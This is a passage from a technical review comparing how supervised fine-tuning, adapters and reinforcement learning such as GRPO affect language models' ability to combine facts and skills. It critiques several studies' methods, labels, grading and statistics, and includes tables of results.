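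SFT can change what a model does with information it already has, for better or worse. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions. Classifiers trained on the models' internal states could tell almost perfectly whether a statement was true, even if it contained "not". Several base models still answered such questions badly, and post-training fixed this. On another task, judging whether a person or an AI wrote a German text, post-training made the answers worse on average. In the two models with checkpoints from each stage, that change happened during SFT.

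Laubrock also added 2,000 correctly labelled judgements of news texts to one fine-tuning dataset. The resulting model got better at judging newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but its judgements of chat messages were reversed. The training data was correct, but the model learned a rule from it that failed on other texts, though the task doesn't involve chaining facts.

### Repairing a model after bad examples

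Training on wrong solutions should do lasting damage if SFT taught mappings too rigid to change. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, tested this with a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model. They inserted realistic errors, such as multiplying instead of dividing, into the GSM8K training solutions and carried each error through to the final answer. They created 361 versions of the data by varying the type, position and share of errors.

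A problem counted as solved if either of two attempts was correct. After SFT, accuracy was 43.6% for the model trained on correct solutions, but averaged only 13.8% for models trained on solutions that all contained an error. The team then applied GRPO on the original problems, rewarding correct answers, and average accuracy rose to about 60% at every level of corruption. The worst model had solved almost no problems after SFT, but after GRPO no model scored more than two points below the one trained on correct solutions.

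Bad SFT data therefore needn't leave a model permanently unable to reason through these problems. But GRPO ran for up to 40,000 steps on problems much like those in the test, so the model may have relearned the skill instead of recovering it. The test also had no new kinds of combination.

Eight short examples with wrong sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, prepared the model for GRPO better than thousands of correct solutions did. Accuracy after GRPO was 69.3% with the eight wrong sums, 60.7% with the correct solutions and 35.0% without any SFT. Misra and colleagues suggest that SFT mainly teaches the form of an answer, and that too much of it limits what the model later explores. However, eight examples with *correct* sums led to only 60.9%. Wrong arithmetic surely doesn't help in itself, so much of the difference could be chance.

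### Combining facts from separate adapters

Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found much more rigid behaviour when they split two facts between adapters. For example, one adapter learned that Zint's spouse is Frosk, and the other learned that Frosk lives in London. They then combined the adapters, either by averaging them or by choosing between them based on the input, and asked where Zint's spouse lives. Six models with 3 to 70 billion parameters answered fewer than 10% of such questions correctly, even when the prompt asked them to write out their steps.

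They explain this with a simplified one-layer model. Let φ(p) be the network's internal features for a prompt p. An adapter that changes the answer to p from "old" to "new" alters the output for any other prompt q by

(new − old) × φ(p)·φ(q) / ‖φ(p)‖²

The fraction is 1 when q is the trained prompt and gets smaller as q has less in common with it. The two-hop question partly resembles both trained prompts, so adding the adapters gives a blend of "Frosk" and "London". The sum doesn't feed the first answer into the second question. Real models have many layers, so the proof doesn't establish what they can do.

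Adding examples to the adapters' training data made a large difference. These examples were about other people, so they didn't reveal the test answers.

| Extra training examples | Two-hop accuracy across six models |
|---|---|
| None | 1–9% |
| Single facts and two-hop answers, without steps | 1–12% |
| Single facts and two-hop answers, with written steps | 74–95% |
| The same with written steps, but in one adapter only | 9–35% |
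| Written steps for other pairs of relations | 43–92% |

Combining adapters can also damage recall. In *Where Should a Document Live*, Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026) trained one adapter per document. Accuracy on financial questions fell from 34.5% with one adapter to 4.9% when they averaged three. But forgetting probably doesn't explain most of the two-hop failures, because the models could use the same facts once their adapters had learned to write steps.

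This is the clearest evidence here that fine-tuning can tie a fact to the form of its prompt. But the set-up is artificial, since developers normally train one set of weights on all their data, and it involves no preference tuning.

### Training on written steps

*Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (Yao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether writing out reasoning steps helps a small transformer trained from scratch. The training data used invented facts about 2,000 entities and 200 relations. The model learned every fact individually, but its two-hop training questions used only 95% of them. The hardest test used two-hop questions built from the other 5%.

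A model trained to give only the final answer eventually learned to answer new questions built from the 95%, but it never learned to answer questions built from the held-out facts, even after millions of training steps. Yao and colleagues describe such models as relying on "fixed input-output mappings". When the training answers included the bridge entity, the model reached near-perfect accuracy on questions from the 95% within about 4,000 steps and also did well on those from the held-out facts.

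To see how the model did this, the team replaced its internal states one at a time and checked whether the answer changed. The model first finds the bridge entity in its middle layers and outputs it. It then finds the answer from that entity and the second relation, without using the start of the question. This second step is the same as answering a single-fact question, so the model can reuse any fact it has learned.

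This circuit was also robust to some bad data. Performance barely changed when fewer than 20% of the examples had a wrong second step, but it fell much more with errors in both steps, even at rates of 5–10%.

Training by imitation can therefore teach a model either a fixed mapping or a reusable procedure, depending on whether the answers include the intermediate step. The procedure relies on writing that step out, so it doesn't show that the model learned to chain facts without writing them out. Imitating reasoning traces can also make larger pretrained models worse at composition, as it did in a matched test that held factual knowledge fixed.

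## Training methods compared with factual knowledge held fixed

In *Composition Collapse* (May 2026), Zhe Yu, Wenpeng Xing and colleagues tried to rule out differences in factual knowledge by counting a question only if the model had shown that it knew every fact involved. GRPO did far better than SFT in their tests. But they didn't test preference tuning, and problems with the questions and marking weaken several of their results.

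### Two checks before a question counts

One of their examples is "Which came first, the telephone or flight?" A model needs two dates to answer it, 1876 for the telephone and 1903 for the Wright brothers' flight. The researchers first make two checks:

1. **Is each fact stable?** They ask for each date in four different wordings, and the model must get it right every time. This rules out most lucky guesses.
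2. **Can the model answer each part alone?** They ask each sub-question separately, in the form in which the full question uses it.

If the model passes both checks, it is asked which event came first. The failure rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions on which the model passed both checks. For example, DeepHermes-3 passed both checks on 19 of the 30 two-event questions and answered 9 of those wrong, a failure rate of 47%.

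The usual compositionality gap uses only the second check. Adding the first removed 15–44% of the questions that would otherwise have counted and lowered each model's overall failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 points. So a modest part of the failure to combine facts measured in other tests may be due to unreliable knowledge of the facts themselves.

The main test has 390 questions built from 79 historical facts. The two-event questions use pairs of events more than 50 years apart. In longer questions, the model must put events in order, or find one that happened after a given event or between two others. Composition depth here roughly means the number of events listed.

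None of these questions has a bridge entity, because a model can look up every date independently and then compare them. The results are therefore weak evidence about questions like the *Frankenstein* one. They also don't measure purely latent reasoning, because the standard prompt included an instruction to write one to four sentences of reasoning before the answer.

### Zero, three and nine failures

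Three released models had nearly the same share of stable facts but very different failure rates on two-event questions. The last column gives the 95% Wilson interval, a standard estimate of the range that probably contains the true failure rate.

| Model | Stable facts | Wrong on two-event questions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 87.7% | 0 of 17 (0%) | 0–18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 89.9% | 3 of 25 (12%) | 4–30% |
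| DeepHermes-3-8B | 88.0% | 9 of 19 (47%) | 27–68% |

The difference between the two Qwen models could easily be due to chance. If three failures were spread at random among their 42 questions, all three would be Qwen2.5's about 20% of the time. The gap between DeepHermes and Qwen2.5 is harder to dismiss, since one that large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time.

The result is also strange. The researchers had included these questions as an easy control, but DeepHermes got about half of them wrong, as guessing would. Yu and colleagues also ran three other tests, which used more questions and gave different results. The table shows failure rates.

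| Test | Qwen3 | Qwen2.5 | DeepHermes | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 short questions on widely known facts | 0% | 10.8% | 16.4% | 16.7% |
| Harder short questions | 3.4% | 50.4% | 40.2% | 47.9% |
| Science and history | 21.0% | 26.5% | 23.9% | 32.5% |

Qwen3 seems to be better at short questions about dates, but most of its advantage disappears when the questions include science. DeepHermes did better than Qwen2.5 on two of the three tests, so its 47% on 19 questions seems to be a quirk of those questions rather than a general weakness. DeepHermes moved ahead of Qwen2.5 on the science and history test, contrary to the researchers' statement that the test preserved the order of the models.

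All the models did badly on long questions, with reported failure rates of at least 75% on questions with eight events. The paper lists Qwen3 and DeepHermes at 100%, but these rates are based on only 11 and 15 questions, and its own breakdown by question type includes one success among Qwen3's 11.

The type of question mattered as much as its length. When a question listed four events, Qwen3 failed on 5 of 13 questions about which event came after another, but on 13 of 14 that asked for a full ranking. This is somewhat expected, because a random guess has a one in four chance of picking the right event but only a one in 24 chance of ranking all four correctly. With eight events, the chances fall to one in eight and one in 40,320. Some of the "collapse" on longer questions therefore happens because the answers are harder to guess.

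### Two labels that don't fit

The study attributes the differences between these models to their training methods. It labels Qwen3-8B as trained with RLVR, Qwen2.5 and Mistral as trained with RLHF, and DeepHermes as trained with SFT on another model's reasoning. The developers' accounts contradict the label for Qwen3-8B and do not support the one for Mistral.

Qwen3-8B's developers trained it mainly by distillation from larger models, instead of using the full training process they gave their largest models. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Qwen3-8B first imitated answers from larger Qwen3 models, then wrote its own answers and learned to match a larger model's probabilities for each token. The larger models had gone through reinforcement learning, so Qwen3-8B may have inherited some of the effects of that training.

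A direct comparison of reinforcement learning and distillation started from an 8-billion-parameter model that had completed the first step. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on the AIME 2024 maths competition from 55.0% to 67.6%. Distillation raised it from 55.0% to 74.4% in about a tenth of the computing time.

The sharpest contrast in *Composition Collapse*, 0% against 47%, is therefore between two distilled models and can't show that reinforcement learning beats imitation. The two also have different base models. The base version of Qwen3-8B scored 60.8% on the MATH test, compared with 20.5% for the base Llama 3 8B, and DeepHermes comes from the closely related Llama 3.1 8B.

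DeepHermes may have had a further disadvantage. According to Nous Research's *DeepHermes 3* model card, its long reasoning requires a particular system prompt. The researchers used a different prompt, so they tested DeepHermes without the behaviour that its training on reasoning traces was meant to produce. They also switched off Qwen3's long reasoning, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but it shows only how each model performs in its ordinary mode.

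The RLHF label for Mistral-7B-Instruct has no clear basis. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) write in *Mistral 7B* that they fine-tuned it on public instruction datasets without "proprietary data or training tricks", and they mention no preference stage. Mistral AI likewise describes the next version only as "instruct fine-tuned" in its *Model Card for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2*. The study doesn't specify which version it used, but based on these descriptions, Mistral belongs with the SFT models.

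The label for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is more accurate. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), its developers used SFT on over a million examples, then DPO on about 150,000 pairs, then GRPO with a reward model trained on preferences. The DPO data mostly covered maths, coding, logic and precise instructions, and paired answers that passed quality checks with answers that failed. So even this model's preference tuning partly rewarded correctness.

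With the labels corrected, the comparison doesn't suggest that preference tuning is especially harmful. Qwen2.5 failed less often than Mistral on the 360 short questions, but the two models differ in pretraining as well as tuning, so this isn't evidence that preference tuning helps either.

### Three ways of training one model

The researchers also ran a controlled test that avoids these differences between models. They trained a small adapter on each of three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using the same two-event and four-event questions. One copy learned to imitate correct answers, and another learned to imitate a chain of reasoning followed by the answer. The third was trained with GRPO. It made eight attempts at each question and received a reward for a correct answer and a small bonus for using the required format.

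| Extra training | Stable facts | Failure, two events | Failure, four events |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6% | 12.0% | 69.8% |
| SFT on answers | 85.3% | 19.0% | 63.8% |
| SFT on reasoning and answers | 85.8% | 23.5% | 76.9% |
| GRPO | 87.1% | 4.2% | 24.5% |

GRPO cut failures on four-event questions by about two thirds, a drop far too large to be due to chance, while the share of stable facts barely changed.

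SFT may have helped slightly, hurt slightly or had no effect. The model without extra training failed on 37 of 53 questions, which gives a 95% interval of 56–80% for its failure rate, and both SFT results fall inside that interval. The results therefore don't establish what Yu and colleagues conclude from the third row, that imitating reasoning "can actively damage composition". Imitating written steps helped the small transformer that Yao and colleagues trained, so imitation isn't harmful in general.

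### Did GRPO practise on the test?

A more serious problem with the GRPO result is that it seems likely the models were trained on the same questions later used to test them. The researchers trained four versions, on 120, 210, 210 and 300 questions. The benchmark contains 30 two-event questions and 90 each with four, six and eight events. Adding up the benchmark questions at the depths used in training gives exactly 120, 210 and 300, and the researchers describe no separate set of training questions.

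If so, the improvement could partly come from memorisation. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because the copy trained to imitate correct answers also trained on these questions and hardly improved. But the GRPO copy made eight attempts at each question every time it came up, so the two copies didn't get the same amount of practice.

Depths that a version never trained on provide a cleaner test. The table shows each version's failure rates and marks these depths with an asterisk.

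| Depths in GRPO training | Two events | Four | Six | Eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0% | 69.8% | 78.9% | 81.1% |
| 2 and 4 | 4.2% | 24.5% | 59.5%* | 74.2%* |
| 2, 4 and 6 | 4.0% | 24.1% | 52.4% | 76.9%* |
| 2, 4 and 6, with longer training and a larger adapter | 0.0% | 8.5% | 27.9% | 71.9%* |
| 2, 4, 6 and 8, with the same changes | 0.0% | 7.8% | 20.6% | 36.0% |

Failure rates fell steeply at depths in the training data and only slightly at other depths. Before GRPO, the model failed on 30 of 37 eight-event questions, which gives a confidence interval of 66–91%. All three asterisked results for eight events lie inside that interval, so there is no clear evidence of transfer to eight-event questions. The drop from 78.9% to 59.5% on six-event questions is the best sign of transfer, but it is only suggestive if it is also based on about 40 questions.

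The models may show this pattern because GRPO training gave them a skill that doesn't extend to longer questions, or because they memorised the answers to particular questions during training. Testing them on new questions with two and four events could show which explanation is right.

They also applied GRPO to Llama 3 8B Instruct, and found failure rates of 17.9% with four events, 42.9% with six and 85.7% with eight. They call this a replication, but they don't report how the model did before GRPO, so we don't know how much of its success came from the training.

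### Right answers marked wrong

Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded each answer against the answer key. To check the grading, one of the researchers marked a sample of answers by hand. Of the answers the researcher marked correct, Gemini accepted 72% of DeepHermes's and 65% of Mistral's, but only 24% of Qwen2.5's. The sample deliberately included many disputed cases, so Gemini was surely more reliable overall. Still, a bias like this would make Qwen2.5 look worse at combining facts than it is.

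Scoring answers by their match with the answer key could also inflate the benefit of GRPO, because the reward used the same kind of match. The model could have earned some of the reward by learning to phrase its answers acceptably. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that short runs of reinforcement learning change formatting much more than reasoning, and the first GRPO run here took about an hour. However, SFT on correct answers should also have taught the accepted phrasing, and it brought little improvement.

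Some of the questions are faulty. A sample question about which event took place between the end of the First World War and the moon landing should have a single answer, but the discovery of penicillin (1928) and the Cuban Missile Crisis (1962) are both options, and both are correct. The sample question about events after the signing of Magna Carta also has at least two right answers, the Black Death and the printing press.

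The answer key for the science and history test has similar problems. Asked what happened after Sputnik 1 but before the moon landing, Qwen3 named Yuri Gagarin's flight in 1961. That is correct, but the key listed the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the researchers cite the reply as an example of losing track of an intermediate fact. Another answer in the key wrongly places the French Revolution between the invention of the light bulb and the end of the First World War.

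These examples cast doubt on the estimate that 72% of failures were genuine. That figure comes from a review of 251 failures from two of the smaller tests, with the other 28% put down to scoring or formatting. If an example like Gagarin's flight can be counted as a genuine failure, the true share is probably lower.

One experiment's reported results are inconsistent. The researchers gave Qwen2.5 invented facts in the prompt to test whether it could combine facts without having to recall them. They report that it got the full question wrong in 32 of the 36 cases where it answered every part correctly, and infer that it has trouble combining facts rather than recalling them. But for one type of question about locations, they also report that it answered 97% of the 33 questions correctly. That would mean one wrong answer, but they count 11. At least one of these figures must be wrong, so the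 experiment can't support their inference.

### More room to reason

Many of the failures disappeared when models could write more. The researchers retested Qwen3-8B on 32 questions it had failed, letting it reason for up to 16,000 tokens, and it answered 23 correctly: 13 of 18 with four events, 7 of 10 with six and 3 of 4 with eight. Its failure rate stayed between 19% and 29% and no longer rose with the number of events.

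Long reasoning helped Qwen3 most on ranking questions. It failed on nearly all of them when it used only a few sentences of reasoning, but on only 4% with long reasoning. Even with long reasoning, it failed on 53% of questions about which event came after another. The researchers take this to mean that some kinds of chain remain difficult even with long reasoning. A simpler explanation for some of these failures is that questions about which event came after another can have several right answers.

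Qwen2.5 also improved when the prompt asked it to think step by step. Its failure rate fell from 69.8% to 39.3% with four events and from 81.1% to 55.6% with eight. But it became less consistent about single facts, with the stable share dropping from 89.9% to 79.7%.

Asking for less reasoning had the opposite effect. The researchers tested Qwen2.5 in three formats on 122 questions whose facts it had learned.

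| Prompt | Correct | Declined for lack of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A few sentences of reasoning, then the answer | 26.2% | 3.3% |
| Answer only | 19.7% | 25.4% |
| Plain question | 15.6% | 45.9% |

The model gave the same answer in all three formats for only 24 of the 122 questions. When asked a plain question, it often responded that it had too little evidence to compare dates it could recall. This is closer to a fixed response pattern than to an inability. Post-training may have caused it, but checking that would require the base model's responses to the same questions.

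These results fit the "hidden" reading better than the "destroyed" one, because the weights stayed the same and most of the failures that the researchers retested disappeared once the model had room to work through the question. They also tried to locate the problem inside Qwen3. They took its internal state at the end of a prompt it had answered correctly and copied it into runs where it had failed. None of the 160 swaps produced the correct answer, but this is weak evidence because the states at that point were nearly identical across questions.

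### Base models that failed the format

The researchers also tested three base models, but almost none of the questions passed their checks. On single facts, Llama 3 8B scored 0.0%, Mistral 7B scored 5.1% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 14.2%. The researchers conclude that base models lack stable knowledge and post-training supplies it.

The base models probably got these scores because they failed at the test's format, not because they lacked knowledge. Meta reports that the same Llama model answers 78.5% of questions on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and Jiang and colleagues report 69.9% for Mistral 7B. Models that can answer most trivia questions surely have some information about the telephone and the moon landing. The TriviaQA tests put five worked examples in the prompt, whereas Yu and colleagues used a chat-style prompt and required tags around the reasoning and the answer. Hugging Face's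 *Welcome Llama 3* notes that the Llama 3 base models have no prompt format.

The researchers also applied GRPO directly to the Mistral base model, using questions with two, four and six events. The trained model passed both checks on 34 of the four-event questions. The run was short and its only feedback was whether answers were acceptable, so it can't have added that much historical knowledge. The model must already have contained most of the dates and learned how to present them during training.

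This model then answered all 34 of those questions correctly, as well as all 26 with six events and all 8 with eight, although it had never trained on eight. These scores are too high to trust, given that the same model got one of the easy two-event questions wrong and every tuned model that hadn't trained on eight events failed on most of the eight-event questions. The researchers suspect that the checks selected unusually easy cases, and they treat the result with caution. If the result held up, it would strongly support the idea that tuning does damage, since the one model without any earlier tuning became by far the best at combining facts. Someone should repeat the test with new questions and human marking.

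The controlled test can't fill the gap either, because it includes no copy trained with DPO or against a reward model built from preferences. Its starting model had also already been through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning from a reward model. If any of those stages had weakened its ability to combine facts, all four versions would share that weakness, and comparing them couldn't reveal it.

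## Reinforcement learning experiments on combining skills

The main reinforcement learning experiments on combining skills reward verified answers rather than preferred ones. They are relevant to preference fine-tuning because RLHF can use the same algorithms. If a model learns to combine skills this way, post-training can teach more than fixed pairings of prompts and responses. If it fails even with accurate rewards, better preference data alone probably wouldn't help.

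Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to combine skills in ways it couldn't before, or only makes it more likely to give solutions it could already produce.

### Counting several attempts

Both sides use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 20% of the time, and after training it solves one every time and the other never.

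| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 89% |
| After training | 50% | 50% |

The 89% comes from 1 − 0.8¹⁰, since the model misses a problem only if all ten attempts fail. Training has made this model better for someone who wants one answer, but the model can no longer solve a problem it used to solve.

In practice, researchers sample at least k answers and calculate the chance that a random k of them would include a correct one. If c of n answers are correct, the estimate for one problem is

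pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With 2 correct answers out of 10, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

### The same solutions, more often

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, coding and visual problems. In maths, the models were trained directly from base models, without SFT. They did better than the base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when allowed tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead with 128 attempts.

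The team also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and tested it during training. The table gives percentages for the problems it trained on and for new ones from the same collection.

| Training steps | Trained problems: pass@1 | pass@256 | New problems: pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

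The first 150 steps more than doubled the model's accuracy on new problems and lowered its score at 256 attempts by less than a point. After that, its accuracy kept improving on the training problems but hardly at all on new ones, and most of the drop at 256 attempts came then. This looks more like the result of training too long on 2,000 problems than of reinforcement learning itself. When Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, three scored slightly above the base model on new problems at 256 attempts, and all six did on MATH500, another set of maths problems.

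The paper's best evidence that the trained models found nothing new comes from comparing the problems each model could solve. Of 30 problems from the 2024 AIME competition, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a group of coding problems, the starting model solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved.

With so many attempts, a model might solve some problems by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of producing the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. To check for this, the team read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models rarely solved. For five of six such AIME problems, the base model had reached the correct answer through valid reasoning at least once. In one, about how many residents of a town own four kinds of object, the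 model got a negative number, rejected this as impossible and tried again until it had the right answer. So a base model can already check and correct its own work, at least occasionally. The pattern was the same in coding, where lucky guesses are much less likely to succeed because a program has to pass every test.

Reduced variety explains only part of the loss. When the team raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its answers were as varied as the base model's, the trained model did slightly better with many attempts but still did worse than the base model.

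By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, did better than its base model however many attempts each was given. SFT can therefore add solutions that the base model lacks, if there is a better model to copy.

### Chaining functions that no model had seen

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that such tests mostly use problems the base model can already solve, which leaves reinforcement learning little to add. They instead made up a task with 25 functions that change a string of letters and have meaningless names such as func_16. For example, one function removes repeated adjacent letters and another reverses the string, so applying them in that order turns "tiheass" into "tiheas" and then "saehit".

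They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in two stages:

1. **Learning the functions.** The model saw the code for one function at a time and worked out what it did to a string. The team kept the correct answers, removed the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples.
2. **Learning to combine them.** The model now saw only the functions' names. Some copies trained with reinforcement learning, on single functions or on pairs. Another copy used rejection fine-tuning, which samples answers, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to imitate them.

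The test problems used functions that hadn't appeared in the second stage, so memorising pairs couldn't help.

| Second stage | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs also raised accuracy on four-function problems from 1% to about 15%. On problems with one or two functions, extra attempts narrowed the trained model's lead, as Yue and colleagues would expect. On five-function problems, the lead grew from 4 points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024 attempts. The training evidently did more than reduce the number of attempts needed to reach answers the earlier model could already find.

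After the first stage, the model ignored all but one of the functions in more than half of its answers to three-function problems. In one reply to a two-function problem, it worked through the inner function and never mentioned the outer one. This is close to what the rigid-mapping hypothesis predicts, since the model had trained only on single functions and often treated problems as if they contained just one. The error mostly persisted after rejection fine-tuning on pairs, but reinforcement learning on pairs removed it, and most of the remaining errors were mistakes in applying one function.

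The same detail makes it less certain that the model learned something new. Llama may have been able to apply two functions in turn before SFT, and training on 116,000 single-function examples may have taught it to stop after one. In that case, reinforcement learning restored an ability that SFT had suppressed. Testing the original Llama on two-function problems, with the functions' code in the prompt, would help settle this.

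The skill also carried over to another task. In Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 99 from 95, 14 and 18 (95 + 18 − 14). A model that had learned two-number Countdown problems and string functions solved about 17% of three-number problems. Reinforcement learning on strings alone raised this to 35% when it included pairs of functions, but only to about 20% when it used single functions. A model with the same string training but no Countdown practice failed completely, so the general ability to combine skills helped only when the model had already learned the particular skills the task required.

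Abdulsalam and colleagues pretrained a transformer themselves on chains of simple symbol replacements, so instruction tuning could not have hidden an ability before reinforcement learning began. As in the string task, rejection fine-tuning helped early on and then levelled off, while reinforcement learning improved the model further. These results suggest that imitating correct answers is less effective than reinforcement learning on both tasks, and they make it less likely that a hidden ability explains the whole gain.

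### How reweighting can look like a new skill

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because making old steps more likely can produce solutions that are new in practice. Suppose a model handles each link in a chain correctly 10% of the time. It will get a four-link chain right about once in 10,000 attempts. If practice on short chains raises its success on each link to 70%, it will get the four-link chain right 24% of the time. The original model could already do each link, but a thousand answers sampled from it would probably not include a correct four-link chain.

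If training penalises drift from the starting model, the penalty limits how much training can raise the chance of a correct answer. The formula for the best preference-tuned model applies here too. When correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, the odds of a correct answer can grow by a factor of e^(1/β), which is about 22,000 for β = 0.1. A solution with a chance of one in 10,000 would then appear 69% of the time, but one with a chance of one in a billion would still appear only about twice in 100,000 attempts.

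Yue and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues left this penalty out of their training runs, so the limit there came from sampling, because GRPO needs at least one success in a group to learn from it. If a model solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts, only about 3% of groups of 64 will contain a success. A developer can get round this by training on easier problems first, but only if that makes the model more likely to solve the harder ones.

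### A language of grid operations

In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, Ma and Anand chose a task that their main model, Qwen3-8B, couldn't do at all before fine-tuning. The model is given three pairs of number grids and has to write a program that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The program can use 119 basic operations, called primitives, such as rotating a grid or changing a colour. It counts as correct only if it also works on 22 pairs the model hasn't seen.

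One of their programs rotates a grid by 90 degrees and then stretches it sideways by the original grid's width. Starting from this grid,

1 2
3 4

the rotation gives

3 1
4 2

and stretching it by two gives

3 3 1 1
4 4 2 2

This program has a depth of two because the stretching depends on the results of other operations. The model can learn about combining operations from such a problem only if it can't solve the problem with one operation. This condition can fail in two ways.

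A program may have more steps than it needs. For example, mirroring the grid from left to right and then from top to bottom gives the same result as a half-turn, so one step can replace the two. Ma and Anand call a program structurally irreducible if no shallower program does the same thing.

Even a program that needs both steps can have examples that one step would explain. For instance, if every starting grid were one column wide, stretching it by its width would change nothing, and rotation alone would explain all three pairs. A problem is observationally irreducible if its examples rule out such shortcuts.

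Ma and Anand fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 450 one-step programs and 100 programs labelled as two-step. The model wrote each program without written reasoning. The table shows how many new two-step problems it solved in 64 attempts after this fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning.

| Two-step training programs | Examples chosen to rule out shortcuts | Examples not chosen this way |
|---|---|---|
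| Both steps needed | 18.3% | 6.9% |
| One step would do | 0.6% | 0.1% |

The 18.3% average excludes one of seven runs, in which training failed. Including that run lowers the average to 16.4%, still far above 0.6%. With 250 good examples instead of 100, the model solved 33.6%. Imitation can therefore teach a model to combine operations, but labelling examples "two-step" isn't enough if they can be solved in one step. Replacing some of the good examples with reducible ones lowered the score gradually, and replacing all of them reduced it to about 1%.

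The same distinction may matter for ordinary multi-hop questions. HotpotQA is a set of such questions based on Wikipedia, but a model can answer some of them from a single passage. Ma and Anand trained models on 500 questions of each kind and tested the models on new questions that needed more than one passage. The F1 score was 0.791 after training on questions that needed several passages, 0.752 after training on those that didn't, and 0.733 after training on ordinary single-hop questions. The differences are small and the questions were sorted only approximately, but the differences are in the same direction as in the grid results.

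Reinforcement learning with GRPO added little to models already trained on good two-step examples. Starting from a model trained on 100 examples, GRPO raised the share of two-step problems solved within 64 attempts by 2.1 percentage points, but it gave no detectable advantage at 512 attempts. Starting from a stronger model trained on 250 examples, it made no detectable difference at any number of attempts.

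One run showed the pattern described by Yue and colleagues more strongly. After GRPO training on two-step problems alone, the model's first-attempt accuracy rose from 2% to 11%, but the share of problems it solved within 64 attempts fell from 24% to 18%. It became more reliable on some problems but no longer solved others.

The lack of progress on three-step problems was partly due to sparse rewards. When Ma and Anand trained only on these problems, the model got at most one right in every 2,048 attempts, so nearly every group of attempts was all wrong and gave no useful feedback. In other runs, they gave partial credit for useful intermediate steps. The model then produced such steps in 36% of its attempts instead of 18%, but it didn't solve detectably more problems. So sparse rewards can't be the whole explanation, although a different reward or a much longer run might still have worked.

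### Practising steps and practising sequences

Developers might hope that a model trained on each skill separately can combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with operations on lists, trees and other data structures. In a single-step problem, the model might have to insert 4 into the list [1, 2, 3] at position 2, counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A multi-step problem might continue by deleting the item at position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

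One study used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on either single steps or sequences of steps, then tested it on problems up to three times as long as those in training. Training on single steps improved performance on those steps but carried over poorly to sequences. Training on sequences improved performance on sequences and mostly maintained or improved it on single steps. OLMo and Llama models showed the same pattern when the sequences mixed insertions with deletions.

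Part of this is simple arithmetic. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will still fail about 26% of 30-step problems, if its errors are independent. He and colleagues prove a more general result:

chance of failing the sequence ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the error rate on single steps like those in training, and C measures how far the sequence leads into situations that the single-step problems rarely covered. C is at least the number of steps, and it grows if, for example, a deletion leaves a tree in a shape that never appeared in those problems. Transfer from sequences to single steps is less likely to fail, because a model usually can't complete a sequence without getting its first step right.

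Each sequence contains several operations, so the models trained on sequences also got more practice in the same number of training steps, but this probably isn't the main reason for the difference. The difference was largest for segment trees, where the model has to build separate branches and then merge their results. All the models were nearly perfect at the single steps for segment trees, but as the trees grew, the whole-tree accuracy of the model trained only on single steps soon fell to near zero. Even the model trained on whole trees got much worse as they grew.

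Experiments on maths problems give similar results. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on separate maths skills often raised accuracy on those skills above 69%, but that in almost all cases the models couldn't reliably use two of them together.

*Composition-RL* (2026) describes a way for models to practise combining skills using problems that developers already have. The method joins two problems so that the answer to the first becomes a value in the second. The table shows accuracy on chains of three problems for models trained with and without chains of two.

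| Model size (parameters) | Without chains | With chains of two |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

The models also improved on standard tests, so they had learned more than how to handle an unusual prompt format. But a model that already solves 40–70% of three-problem chains can clearly combine answers, so training may mostly have made it more consistent. Somewhat surprisingly, the 30-billion-parameter model started below the 14-billion-parameter one, perhaps partly because the format was unfamiliar.

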